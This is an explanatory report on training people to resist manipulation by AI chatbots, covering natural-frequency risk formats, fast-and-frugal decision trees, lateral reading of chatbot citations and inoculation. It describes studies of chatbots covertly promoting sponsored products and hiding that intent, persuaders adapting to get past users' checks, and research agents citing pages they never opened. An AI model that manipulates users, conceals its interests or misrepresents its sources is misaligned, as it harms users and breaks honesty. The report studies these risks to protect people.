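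Among students who had never studied the topic, the frequency group got 75 per cent correct after a month and the formula group got 59 per cent. But the frequency group had started at 69 per cent, and a rise of 6 points could easily be chance. Much of the gap arose because the formula group ended up below its starting point.

| Study and training | Before | Straight after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
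| Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer: formula | near 0% | about 60% | about 20% (5 weeks) |
| Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer: frequencies | near 0% | 75–90% | still high (5 weeks) |
| Steib and colleagues: no training | 15% | 26% | 25% (8 weeks) |
| Same study: probability tree | 15% | 58% | 38% |
| Same study: frequencies only | 15% | 56% | 34% |
| Same study: frequencies with double tree | 15% | 72% | 57% |
| Kim and colleagues: formula | 69% | 86% | 68% (1 month) |
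| Same study: frequency tree | 69% | 87% | 72% |

The probability tree in the table, the diagram schools usually teach, has percentages on its branches and no counts. It did as well as frequencies without a drawing, which bears on an old dispute about why counts help. Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that people learned about risk by meeting one case after another, so the mind handles counts better than percentages. Their critics argue that counts help because they show which groups are contained in which, so anything else that shows this should also work. Fenwick and colleagues describe an experiment by Sirota and colleagues that taught students with diagrams, using either frequency or chance wording. Both versions worked, and the data favoured no difference between them. If the critics are right, a course should spend its time on drawing the groups, and Steib and colleagues' results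 also support this approach.

Nearly all these participants were university students, many of them future doctors. In Steib and colleagues' study, students with better school grades in mathematics generally gained more from the training. Immediately after the course, though, the double tree helped strong and weak students about equally. A course for the general public would probably work less well than the table suggests, and the people most confused by percentages might benefit least.

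### Changing the numbers instead of the reader

Feufel and colleagues tested whether it is better to teach people to convert percentages to counts or to give them the counts directly. They set 577 medical students two problems before and after a one-hour class on frequency trees. In one problem, the students were given percentages and had to estimate how likely a poisonous mushroom was to be red. In the other, they were given counts and had to estimate how likely a man from a small town was to sing in its choir.

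| | Problem in percentages | Problem in counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the class | 36% correct | 68% correct |
| After the class | 64% correct | 89% correct |

Trained students given percentages did no better than untrained students given counts (64 against 68 per cent, a difference that could be chance). An hour of teaching achieved about as much as rewriting the question to use counts. Rewriting takes much less effort, since one person does it once and every reader benefits, including people who would never take a course. Readers also don't have to remember anything, so the benefit doesn't fade.

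The comparison is imperfect because the problems differed in more than their format. The choir problem says that 100 of the 500 singers and 300 of the 500 other residents are men, so the reader only has to divide 100 by 400. The mushroom problem has three colours, and the reader must combine two of them. Feufel and colleagues accept that it may have been slightly harder. They also had no untrained control group, and they tested the students straight after the class on the same two problems. The class would probably have looked less effective in a later test.

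The class still helped students who were given counts, raising their score from 68 to 89 per cent. Feufel and colleagues therefore recommend both measures, but if a health service can afford only one, these results favour changing the format.

Giving numbers as natural frequencies is feasible when writers want readers to understand them. Hoffrage and colleagues list several medical bodies that recommend the format, including the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, and the United Kingdom's medicines regulator. But a chatbot writes new sentences in every conversation, and the company behind it may profit from the more confusing version. Unless a rule requires the chatbot to give counts, readers still have to rely on their own skill.

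She does have one advantage over someone reading a leaflet, because she can ask the chatbot for the numbers in another form. She only has to remember one question, "Out of 10,000 people like me, how many have a stroke with the drug, and how many without it?", and the chatbot does the conversion. By asking it, she also requests the base rate, which "halves your risk" leaves out. The chatbot may invent the figures, so she would have to check both elsewhere, but checking two numbers is much easier than checking everything it says.

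### An experiment with a persuader in it

None of these studies put a trained person in front of a persuader, human or artificial. Their participants solved set problems or judged written scenarios, and knew that the exercise was about numbers. Feufel and colleagues let students take as long as they liked. A person talking to a chatbot may face a new claim every 23 seconds, with no indication of which ones to work out on paper. People who can do the calculation will probably do it sometimes in conversation, but we can only guess how often.

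An experiment could test whether the training protects people by using two drugs that each halve a risk. One lowers it from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the other from 2,000 in 10,000 to 1,000 in 10,000. Half the participants take a 30-minute course on double trees that includes practice at spotting a missing base rate, and the rest take an unrelated course of the same length. Each participant then talks to a chatbot that recommends one of the drugs. Researchers instruct the chatbot to say nothing false, to describe the benefit as "half the risk", and to give the counts only to people who ask. Afterwards, participants rate how willing they would be to take the drug, from 0 to 100.

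If the training works, people should become less willing to take the first drug and about as willing as before to take the second. If they became less willing to take either, the course would have only taught suspicion. The transcripts would show whether people who bought the first drug didn't think to ask for the counts or asked and bought it anyway.

Two more groups would make the result useful for policy. One would skip the course and learn only the question about 10,000 people. The other would get no training but talk to a chatbot that always states the counts. To see which effects last, the researchers would bring everyone back after eight weeks, without a reminder, to discuss a different product.

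The main comparison would need roughly 3,100 people, or about 785 for each combination of course and drug. That would give the researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if the course lowers willingness to take the first drug by 5 points more than willingness to take the second, on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. The total doesn't include the extra groups or allow for people who don't come back. It is less than half the number who took part in the experiments that set AI against debaters and fundraisers.

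## Can a few simple rules catch manipulation?

Converting percentages into counts takes time, and people have little of it in a fast conversation. A different kind of training teaches people to ignore most of what a persuader tells them and base their decision on two or three points. Psychologists call such rules of thumb heuristics, which Herzog and Hertwig define as rules that leave out information to make decisions faster and sometimes more accurate.

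A fast-and-frugal tree is a heuristic made up of a short list of yes/no questions. *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a tree in which each question has at least one exit, meaning an answer that ends the decision, and the last question has two. A tree with three questions therefore has four exits, and many cases need only the first question. Hoffrage and colleagues describe how to make one by heavily pruning a tree of natural frequencies.

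*The power of simplicity* describes a well-known example from a Michigan hospital. Doctors there sent about 90 per cent of patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit, though only about a quarter of them needed it, and the unit became overcrowded. A chart of some 50 probabilities, used with a pocket calculator, did better, but doctors disliked using a tool they didn't understand. Two researchers replaced it with three questions. A patient with a particular anomaly on the electrocardiogram went to coronary care. Anyone else whose main complaint was not chest pain went to an ordinary bed. The rest went to coronary care only if they had any of a few other risk factors.

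### When a few questions are enough

Defenders of heuristics argue that how well a rule works depends on how well it fits the structure of its environment, an idea they call ecological rationality. A simple rule does well when one clue outweighs all the others together, because the clues it leaves out couldn't have changed the answer. It also does well when there are few past cases to learn from, because a complex model may fit coincidences in those cases rather than real patterns.

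Keller and Katsikopoulos review comparisons of simple and complex methods on real data in *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*. Across 20 data sets, a rule that used the most informative clue, and moved to the next only if the first didn't separate the options, was right 76 per cent of the time. Linear regression, which weighs every clue, did equally well. On 30 classification problems, the best complex method was 82 per cent accurate and the best simple one 78 per cent when there were many cases to learn from. With few cases, the figures were 76 and 75 per cent.

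These comparisons involve no opponent. A school doesn't change its dropout rate to mislead a statistician, but a persuader can change the clues that people look for.

### One hundred pieces of advice

Suppose a woman receives 100 pieces of advice from chatbots, of which 20 are manipulative and 80 honest. (All the figures in this example are invented.) She asks two questions:

1. Does the adviser gain if I say yes? If not, accept the advice.
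2. Does an independent source confirm the key claim? If so, accept the advice. Otherwise, reject it.

She accepts 60 pieces of advice at once because the adviser doesn't gain from them. The adviser gains from the other 40, of which 16 are manipulative and 24 are honest. An independent source confirms the key claim in 4 of the manipulative cases and 18 of the honest ones, so she accepts those and rejects the other 12 manipulative and 6 honest pieces. Of the 82 pieces she accepts, 8 are manipulative.

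The same questions can produce a stricter or more lenient rule. The table assumes that sources confirm a quarter of manipulative claims and three-quarters of honest ones, whether or not the adviser stands to gain.

| Rule | Manipulative advice rejected (of 20) | Honest advice rejected (of 80) | Claims to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check only if the adviser gains | 12 | 6 | 40 |
| Check everything | 15 | 20 | 100 |
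| Reject if the adviser gains, check the rest | 19 | 38 | 60 |

If she checked everything, she would catch three more manipulative pieces of advice, but she would also reject 14 more honest ones and do 60 more checks. The strictest rule catches almost all the manipulative advice but rejects nearly half the honest advice. It might suit someone choosing a pension, where a bad decision is expensive and good advice is available elsewhere, but it would not suit someone choosing a film.

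### A persuader that adapts

Suppose the AI now hides its interest, so that the first question flags only 8 of the 20 manipulative pieces of advice. If sources still confirm a quarter of these, the woman rejects 6 instead of 12. She still rejects 6 honest pieces, so half of the advice she rejects is now honest. She has no way of noticing the change, because she asks the same questions as before and finds fewer reasons for suspicion.

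The rule is weakest at its first question, because a persuader that appears disinterested never faces the second. A persuader can also choose claims that independent sources will confirm. If sources confirmed three-quarters of the manipulative claims, as they do the honest ones, she would catch only 2 of the 20 pieces of manipulative advice, or 10 per cent. She already rejects 7.5 per cent of honest advice by mistake, so the rule would barely distinguish manipulative advice from honest advice. Choosing such claims may be easy for an AI, because in the political experiments true claims persuaded about as well as false ones.

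*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well a chatbot can hide that it is promoting sponsored products. The researchers had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive, and secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search page ranked sponsored books near the top, 22 per cent of people chose one, compared with 61 per cent when a chatbot actively promoted them. Only 22 per cent of the people who talked to this chatbot noticed any bias, and this fell to 15 per cent when the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent.

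Knowing about the interest wasn't enough to protect people either. Another group received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, so they didn't need to ask the first question, but 56 per cent still chose a sponsored book. The difference from 61 per cent could be due to chance. This group had no second question to ask, and the sponsored books were on average no worse than the others, so many may have seen no reason to resist.

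Concealment reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 61 to 41 per cent, which halved the chatbot's advantage over the 20 per cent expected by chance. In the invented example, hiding the interest lets 14 manipulative pieces of advice through instead of 8. If each then persuaded half as well, the persuader would gain nothing by hiding. A rule that many people use might therefore protect them by forcing persuaders to be subtle, even if few people catch a persuader. But Salvi and colleagues tested concealment only by instructing existing models, and a model trained by a company to persuade subtly might lose much less persuasiveness.

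How much an attacker loses by evading a rule also matters outside AI. Keller and Katsikopoulos built a decision tree to help soldiers at checkpoints in Afghanistan identify suicide bombers in cars. Its first rule is to treat a car with more than one occupant as civilian. An attacker could evade this rule by bringing a passenger, as the researchers point out, but the group behind the attack would then lose two people instead of one.

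Wording and tone are much easier to change. For *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman asked 4,600 people to tell AI-written personal profiles from human-written ones. People did little better than chance, partly because they took features such as first-person pronouns and talk of family as signs of a human author. When the researchers selected AI profiles that fitted these expectations, people judged them human 66 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for profiles written by humans.

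A written guide can fail in the same way. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) recruited five people who were very good at spotting AI-written articles and compiled a guidebook from their explanations. Using the guidebook, GPT-4o caught 80 per cent of the articles written by one OpenAI model, but 3 per cent when that model wrote articles designed to sound human. One of the five people, who relied too heavily on signs of informality, caught none of the human-sounding articles, while the majority vote of all five caught every one.

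Both studies are about recognising AI text, not manipulation, but they suggest a problem for mass training. It is hard to fool people with a single trick when they look for different signs, but if a campaign teaches everyone the same three questions, persuaders can design their messages to get past those three. The campaign can't keep the questions secret, because people have to understand them to use them.

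### Questions that are hard to game

Rebitschek (2024), in *Boosting Consumers*, advises designers to choose clues that are causally related to what they want to detect. A professional-looking website is a poor clue to an honest lender, because a dishonest lender can buy one. The total cost of a loan is a better clue to a bad deal, because the lender can lower it only by offering a better deal.

By this standard, the hardest questions to game are those that people can answer without relying on the chatbot:

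- *What will I pay in total?* A loan's instalments add up to the same total however the chatbot describes them. The figures have to come from the contract, because the chatbot may misstate them.
- *Who pays for this service?* Asking the chatbot is nearly useless. A published list of commissions is better, but only if the law requires companies to publish one accurately.
- *Would I still want this tomorrow?* Waiting defeats a false deadline. It does less against a good one-sided argument, which may seem just as convincing in the morning.
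- *What does someone with nothing to gain say against it?* This is harder to game than asking for confirmation, because a persuader can choose true claims but can't remove the objections to them. The answer depends on finding a source that the persuader doesn't control.

Questions about manner, such as whether the adviser is flattering or pushy, are easier for a persuader to get around. They may still be worth asking, because a persuader that stops flattering and pushing may lose some influence. Nobody has compared how well these questions work against an AI, so the ranking is based on reasoning about what a persuader can change.

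For expensive decisions, people can also remove the weak first exit and check every key claim. In the invented example, this catches 15 of the 20 manipulative pieces of advice even when the AI hides its interest. It fails if the AI also uses only claims that sources confirm as often as they confirm honest ones.

### Do people learn and use such rules?

People can learn fast-and-frugal trees quickly. Keller and colleagues taught 186 people to classify approaching vehicles in a military simulation, using one of three aids: the checkpoint tree, a fuller tree that always asked every question, or a table. All three gave the same answers. People using the checkpoint tree made errors in about 10 per cent of trials, compared with 13 per cent for the other two. In a surprise test 12 to 15 minutes later, they reproduced the tree with 98 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 91 per cent for the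 fuller tree and 82 per cent for the table. Their recall didn't depend on how well they handled numbers. But the delay was too short to show whether people would remember the tree in the long term.

Remembering a rule is only useful if it improves decisions. Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson (2020), in *Training Fast and Frugal Heuristics in Military Decision Making*, derived a three-clue rule from the decisions of British Army instructors and taught it to junior officers and cadets in about two hours. In a randomised trial with 58 participants, those who learned the rule came no closer to the experts' decisions than those who used the standard method, but they found the task less mentally demanding, which could help in a fast conversation. The rule covered only one kind of mission, and the trial tested people straight after training.

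Evidence from the field is more limited. Keller and Katsikopoulos applied their checkpoint tree to reports of 1,053 incidents involving harmless vehicles and estimated that it would have cut civilian casualties from 204 to 78. They did not test the tree in a trial, and their estimate assumes that soldiers would have followed it. The reports also contained too little information about the seven actual attacks to show how many the tree would have caught.

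Of these decision trees, the ones Rebitschek and colleagues built for German consumers are the closest to everyday persuasion. They collected hundreds of real web pages, asked experts to judge them, and looked for clues that ordinary readers could check. The tree for health information flagged nine in ten of the pages that experts thought unsuitable for an informed decision, but passed only six in ten of the suitable ones.

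In laboratory experiments with 204 people, a decision tree for telling news from opinion raised accuracy from 74 to 78 per cent. Most of the gain came from recognising real news, so the tree didn't simply make people more suspicious. An early version of the investment tree did seem to have that effect. It halved the median amount people said they would invest for retirement, from €1,000 to €500, without helping them choose the better offers more often. Their caution was probably sensible, because experts judged that nearly four in five of the offers people found gave too little information for an informed decision. Where most offers are honest, the same caution would cost people money. Rebitschek calls even good trees a temporary solution, because clues lose their value and sellers learn to satisfy them.

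Nobody appears to have tested a fast-and-frugal tree on people whom an AI was trying to manipulate. In the nearest study, *Think First, Verify Always* (Aydin, 2025) randomly assigned 151 Americans to one of two three-minute lessons. One taught people to pause before urgent requests, ask who benefits if they believe a claim, and check the claim with at least one other source. These steps resemble the questions in the invented tree, but the lesson didn't put them in a fixed order or tell people what to decide based on the answers. The other lesson covered device security, such as passwords and backups.

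Immediately afterwards, the first group answered 65.3 per cent of an 18-item quiz correctly and the second group 57.4 per cent. The difference of 7.9 percentage points (*d* = 0.52) is unlikely to be due to chance and amounts to about one and a half more correct answers per person. The first group scored 11 points higher on five items that asked people to compare a statement with a source, but only 4 points higher on eight items about isolated statements, such as a report of liquid water on Pluto. The 4-point difference could easily be due to chance.

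Several items measured something other than resistance to manipulation. One was about whether a company should publish the names of employees who were likely to click on fraudulent links, and another was about what to record first after a suspicious email. Three items described emails, such as a chief executive's request for gift cards. The best response to each was to check through an official channel, as the lesson had just taught, so someone who distrusted every email would have got all three right.

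Aydin measured what people said they would do in the same session as the lesson and didn't test them again later. No AI tried to persuade them or changed its approach after they learned the rule.

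## Does source checking work when the source is a chatbot?

To answer a question without relying on the chatbot, people have to leave the conversation and find a trustworthy source. Teachers have a tested method for doing this, but they developed it for websites, and a chatbot's reply lacks some of what the method relies on.

### Leaving the page

Lateral reading means judging a source by leaving it and checking what independent sources say about it. Professional fact-checkers do this when they land on an unfamiliar website, opening new tabs to look up who runs it before reading much of it. *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) reports that historians and undergraduates tend to stay on the page, and that dubious sites fooled them far more easily than they fooled fact-checkers.

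Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, studied a course that divides the method into four moves:

1. *Look for trusted work.* Search for what credible sources have already published about the claim.
2. *Find the original.* Trace a photograph or an article back to where it first appeared.
3. *Investigate the source.* Find out who publishes the page and what they want. Searching for the site's name plus the word "Wikipedia" is a quick way to start.
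4. *Circle back.* If the search is going nowhere, start again.

Checklists, by contrast, keep the reader on the page. With a popular one, the CRAAP test, she evaluates a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. She can judge many of these by studying the page, but whoever made the page chose its date, list of references and statement of purpose.

*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar course in American high schools. One lesson shows that the look of a page can make a source seem more or less trustworthy than it is. The teacher first judges the Against Malaria Foundation by its website, which has a dot-com address, a plain design and prominent requests for money. Students then search elsewhere and learn that GiveWell, an organisation that rates charities, considers it highly cost-effective, so a student who was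 suspicious of everything would misjudge it. Next comes a post by a doctor with more than 280,000 followers. It looks credible until students discover that he sells supplements and that the US drug regulator has warned his company three times about illegal health claims.

### What students learned

Brodsky and colleagues compared 136 first-year university students who took the course with 94 who had ordinary civics lessons from the same four instructors. The trained students had six class sessions and three homework assignments on the method. Before and after the course, both groups rated how much they trusted four pieces of online content and explained why. Students got full marks on a problem only if they searched elsewhere and reached the right conclusion. Some of the content was accurate, so distrusting everything was not enough.

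Before the course, 7 per cent of all students got full marks on at least one problem. Afterwards, 61 per cent of the trained students did, but they averaged full marks on only about one problem in four. The untrained students almost never got full marks. The marks depended on written explanations, so anyone who searched without mentioning it got no credit, and the trained students had learned what to mention.

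The results were weakest on the problem closest to persuasion by an interested party. In one version of it, students judged a mining association's video about coal technology. Only 14 per cent of trained students got full marks on this type of problem, compared with 44 per cent on the fake news problem. A wide range of trust ratings counted as correct, so most of those who failed had probably not looked up the organisation.

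Before the course, students reported checking information in these ways between "sometimes" and "often", but hardly any of them did so in the test. Surveys that ask people whether they verify what a chatbot tells them probably also overstate how much they check.

Wineburg and colleagues taught six lessons over three months to 271 students and compared them with 228 in regular classes. The trained students improved significantly more. One task was to evaluate a climate change website run by an organisation that fossil fuel companies sponsor. According to Andrews, the trained students doubled their scores but still earned only half the possible points. An earlier pilot with 441 students had persuaded the researchers to teach fewer strategies more thoroughly.

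Brodsky and colleagues did not test their students again later, but a Canadian programme called CTRL-F did. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues report in *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* that 994 students took the delayed test. According to the programme's press release, *New Canadian CTRL-F program significantly boosts students' ability to spot misinformation*, the use of lateral reading rose from 11 per cent before the lessons to 59 per cent after them and had not fallen about six weeks later. This is encouraging, but the test asked students to evaluate sources, which a chatbot does not prompt its users to do.

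### When searching backfires

Simply telling people to search online can make them more likely to believe misinformation. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles that professional fact-checkers had also rated. The table shows how searching changed the share of articles that people rated as true, in percentage points.

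| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Searchers compared with non-searchers | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3. Same design and articles, 3 to 6 months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Same design, articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5. Searchers who had to use Google, compared with non-searchers | +10.7 | +15.0 |

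The change in discernment is the second column minus the first. Discernment rose by 1.5 points in the first experiment and 4.3 in the fifth, and fell by between 1.9 and 5 points in the other three. Most of these differences could be due to chance. Searching mainly made people believe more of what they read, whether or not it was true. In the second experiment, nearly 18 per cent of those who had correctly rated an article as false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 6 per cent of those who had wrongly rated it true changed theirs to "false".

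The likely reason is that some searches returned unreliable sites. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded people's Google results. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This doesn't prove that the results caused the rise, because people chose their own search terms, and those who chose badly may have differed in other ways.

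Search terms strongly affected what people saw. About 9 per cent of queries were just the article's headline or web address, and 77 per cent of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 per cent of other queries. One misleading article warned of an "engineered famine". Among searches that included the word "famine", 63 per cent returned an unreliable site if "engineered" came before it, and none did otherwise. Reputable outlets don't use the phrase, so a search for it mostly finds sites repeating the same story, which looks like confirmation.

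These results don't contradict the classroom studies, because Aslett and colleagues told people to search without teaching them how. A student who looks up the publisher avoids searching with the headline's wording. People with better digital skills were somewhat less likely to paste in the headline, which suggests that teaching could help, but we can only guess that trained students would have escaped the effect.

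The same trap could arise with a chatbot. If the chatbot gives its claim a distinctive name and the user searches for that name, she may find only pages that support the claim. She is safer searching for the claim in her own words.

### What a chatbot's reply leaves out

Lateral reading starts with looking up a source by name, and a chatbot's reply may not name one. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of 1,140 AI answers to questions about mental health, found no citations in 7.3 per cent of them. The share was 14.5 per cent for ChatGPT and 0.3 per cent for Perplexity, an AI search service.

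More often, the reply cites too many sources to check easily. In English, the typical answer in the audit had between 10 and 12 citations. A publisher's reputation is some evidence about everything on its website, but a reply blended from a dozen pages has no comparable reputation. Looking up the company behind the chatbot may reveal that it earns a commission, but not whether a particular sentence is true. Looking up every cited site would take a dozen searches, and in that time a persuasive chatbot could make dozens more claims.

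The number of citations is also a poor guide to quality. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that chatbots that cited sources more often did not answer questions about the news more accurately. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and saw answers with no citations, one or five. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had taken the links at random from other people's questions. They trusted answers with relevant links more than answers with random ones, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

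A chatbot may cite a page without having opened it. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), two AI research systems that used OpenAI's search tool opened between 9 and 30 per cent of the pages they cited, depending on the system and the set of questions. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 opened at most 3.5 per cent. These figures count only full pages, and the systems may have received useful extracts from the search results.

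A reader who opens every link sees only the sources the chatbot selected. Checking whether they support its claims will catch some fabrications, but a one-sided case can have accurate citations. The links don't count as outside sources for lateral reading, so she still has to look for others herself.

### Few people open the links

Most people don't open the source links. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) analysed the desktop browsing of American households from October 2024 to July 2025. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used the March 2025 browsing records of 900 adults. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) observed 12 students using nine chatbots.

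| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | ChatGPT sessions that led to a visit to an outside website | 5.4% |
| Same study | Google queries that led to such a visit | 31.1% |
| Pew Research Center | Visits to a Google page with an AI summary in which the user clicked a link in the summary | 1% |
| Ding and colleagues | Answers with citations where the participant moved the mouse over one | 9.8% |
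| Ouyang and Narechania | Click rate on references, for the chatbot with the highest rate | about 12% |

The gap between ChatGPT and Google partly reflects what people use them for. Many ChatGPT sessions involve no web search, and some tasks, such as writing a birthday poem, don't require checking sources. But Shi and colleagues also found that 74 per cent of households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it during the ten months, compared with 10 per cent for Google. Ouyang and Narechania's study is tiny, but its participants had a strong reason to check sources, because the researchers had asked them to judge whether the answers were accurate. They still rarely clicked links, and mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5.

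None of these figures measures checking directly. Some people follow a link to buy something, and the researchers would have missed anyone who checked a claim in a separate tab or on their phone. People's own accounts, from interviews or diaries, could fill this gap. In *Learning by Chatting* (2026), which compared people using ChatGPT with people using Google, a few participants wrote that they intended to verify ChatGPT's information, but none described doing it.

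No published experiment appears to have tested whether training makes people open a chatbot's citations or check its claims elsewhere. The closest study, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. Two days later, the 76 trained pupils and 40 untrained ones solved science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts that sometimes left out important information. After accepting one of these incomplete prompts, trained pupils asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for untrained pupils.

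A short workshop can change what young people do with a chatbot, at least for two days. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to groups by timetable instead of at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. More importantly, the pupils learned to ask the chatbot for a better answer, but neither the workshop nor the test covered checking answers against outside sources. A follow-up question helps when an answer is incomplete, but if the chatbot is trying to persuade the pupil, the question gives it another chance to do so.

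Greater awareness doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), 45 frequent chatbot users installed a browser tool that flagged problems such as overconfidence and flattery in chatbot replies. After two weeks, nearly all reported being more aware of the risks, but this did not necessarily lead to a detectable change in their behaviour.

If a course doubled the rate at which ChatGPT users follow links, nearly nine sessions in ten would still not include a visit to an outside site. Few sessions need checking, so that would not necessarily be a poor result. The browsing data can't show how often people check before they borrow money, take a medicine or vote, which would be more useful to know than the overall rate.

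### When the checker is also an AI

People who leave a chatbot to check a claim may end up reading another AI's answer. Pew found that 18 per cent of Google searches in March 2025 produced an AI summary, as did 60 per cent of those beginning with a question word such as "who" or "why". Someone who has just been chatting in full sentences is likely to search the same way. Users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits when they saw a summary and 15 per cent when they didn't.

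In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants were 21 percentage points more accurate at judging news items when an AI helped them, but they did not get better at judging items alone. By the fourth week, their unaided accuracy straight after using the AI had fallen by 15.3 points, mostly because they missed more fake items. Their accuracy before each session with the AI had not changed significantly, so they had probably become less careful after getting help, rather than lost a skill. This kind of help is not a boost, because people do no better once it is gone.

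A second AI is also less independent than a second witness. Two models trained on much the same text can make the same error, and two search tools can cite the same bad page. Elangovan and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by having a model from a different company review each reply. That removes the first company's commercial interest, but not the errors the models share. It is safer for users to have an AI find a document, such as a contract or a regulator's register, and then read it themselves.

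### One claim, checked outside the chat

Nobody can check everything a chatbot claims, so people have to choose what to check. Suppose the woman with the broken boiler describes the fault to the shopping app's chatbot, which advises her to buy a new boiler with the £1,000 loan. (The details are invented.) The chatbot makes four claims, and for each one she asks what she would do if it were false.

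| The chatbot's claim | What she would do if it were false |
|---|---|
| New boilers use a fifth less gas | Still replace a boiler that can't be repaired |
| Nobody makes the fan that failed any more, so a repair is impossible | Repair the boiler and not borrow |
| Boiler prices will rise next month | Take longer to choose |
| Most customers pay in instalments | The same as before |

The case for the loan depends on whether the boiler's fan is still available. She copies the model number from the label on the boiler, not from the chat, and searches for it with the words "replacement fan". She leaves out the chatbot's phrase, "discontinued legacy unit", and skips the AI summary at the top of the results. Then she looks up the manufacturer's phone number and calls to ask whether it still supplies the fan.

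If the manufacturer still sells the fan and a local engineer offers to fit it for £240, she can ignore the other three claims. If the part is unavailable, the chatbot was right about the repair, and the decision depends on the cost of the loan, which she has learned to work out herself.

This method has an advantage over looking for suspicious claims, because the chatbot can make any claim sound solid but can't easily control which one her decision depends on. That follows from her own alternatives. The chatbot can still hide an alternative, such as a grant she could get towards a new boiler, and checking the fan won't reveal the omission. She also needs to search for how other people pay for a broken boiler, preferably on the site of an advice charity that earns nothing from the answer.

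The method suits decisions that depend on one or two facts. It would be much less effective against the political chatbots, because removing one of their many claims leaves most of their argument intact.

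## Does teaching manipulation techniques make people discerning or distrustful?

Inoculation tries to teach people to recognise manipulation as they read it, so that they can resist it without leaving the conversation. They study weakened examples before they meet the real thing. Researchers have tested inoculation on tens of thousands of people, mostly by asking them to rate headlines or social media posts, but still disagree about whether it makes people better judges or just more suspicious.

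### From beliefs to techniques

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in 1961, by analogy with vaccination. According to *Pre Bunking and Debunking* (2025), he worked with college students and "cultural truisms", beliefs that almost everyone in a society shares, for example that people should brush their teeth. People rarely hear anyone attack these beliefs, so they have no practice defending them.

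Inoculation first warns people that an attack is coming, which makes them feel that their view is under threat and gives them a reason to prepare. It then presents a weak version of the attack with a refutation, which shows them how to answer it. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, notes that McGuire and later reviewers found this method more protective than giving people more reasons for what they already believed. A 2010 meta-analysis found that the protection extended to counterarguments the lesson hadn't covered.

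Suppose a teacher is preparing a class for high-pressure selling. She warns them that sellers will try to rush them, and shows them a weak example: "Buy this toaster today or never eat toast again." She explains that this is a false dichotomy, which presents two options as if there were no others, and asks the class to name others. Months later, one student's boiler breaks, and a chatbot tells her that she can either borrow £1,000 now or let her children freeze. If the lesson worked, she will think of a third option, such as borrowing an electric heater for a week.

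McGuire's original method protects a belief whether or not it is true, so a teacher could use it just as well to protect a mistaken belief about vaccines. Most recent versions teach people to recognise manipulation techniques instead. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, give two reasons for the change. It is often hard to establish the facts, especially in politics, and the same few techniques turn up in many different messages. The newer versions also have to meet a harder test, because people must reject manipulative messages and still accept honest ones, rather than just keep a belief they already hold.

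### A game and a set of videos

The best-known inoculation game is *Bad News*, a free browser game that has had more than a million players. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, describes how it works. The player spreads misinformation and tries to gain followers while staying credible. She sees posts like those on Twitter and chooses what to do next. She earns a badge for using each of six techniques: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories, and trolling, which means provoking outrage. If she chooses a more responsible option, the game prompts her to reconsider.

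Videos take less time. Roozenbeek and colleagues made five 90-second videos, one each on emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. Each video warns viewers about the technique, explains why it is misleading, and then shows harmless examples, such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The researchers kept the examples funny and non-political so that viewers wouldn't feel the video was attacking their side.

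Roozenbeek and colleagues tested the videos by randomly assigning 5,416 Americans to watch one of them or a neutral video. Everyone then rated ten invented posts, each shown at random in a manipulative or a neutral version. The videos improved people's ability to identify the manipulation technique by an average *d* of about 0.5, but their ability to tell trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones by only about 0.2.

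### Separating discernment from distrust

Signal detection theory lets researchers measure discernment and distrust separately. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, traces the theory to studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator could catch more enemy planes by getting better at reading the screen, or by reporting every blip, which also raised more false alarms.

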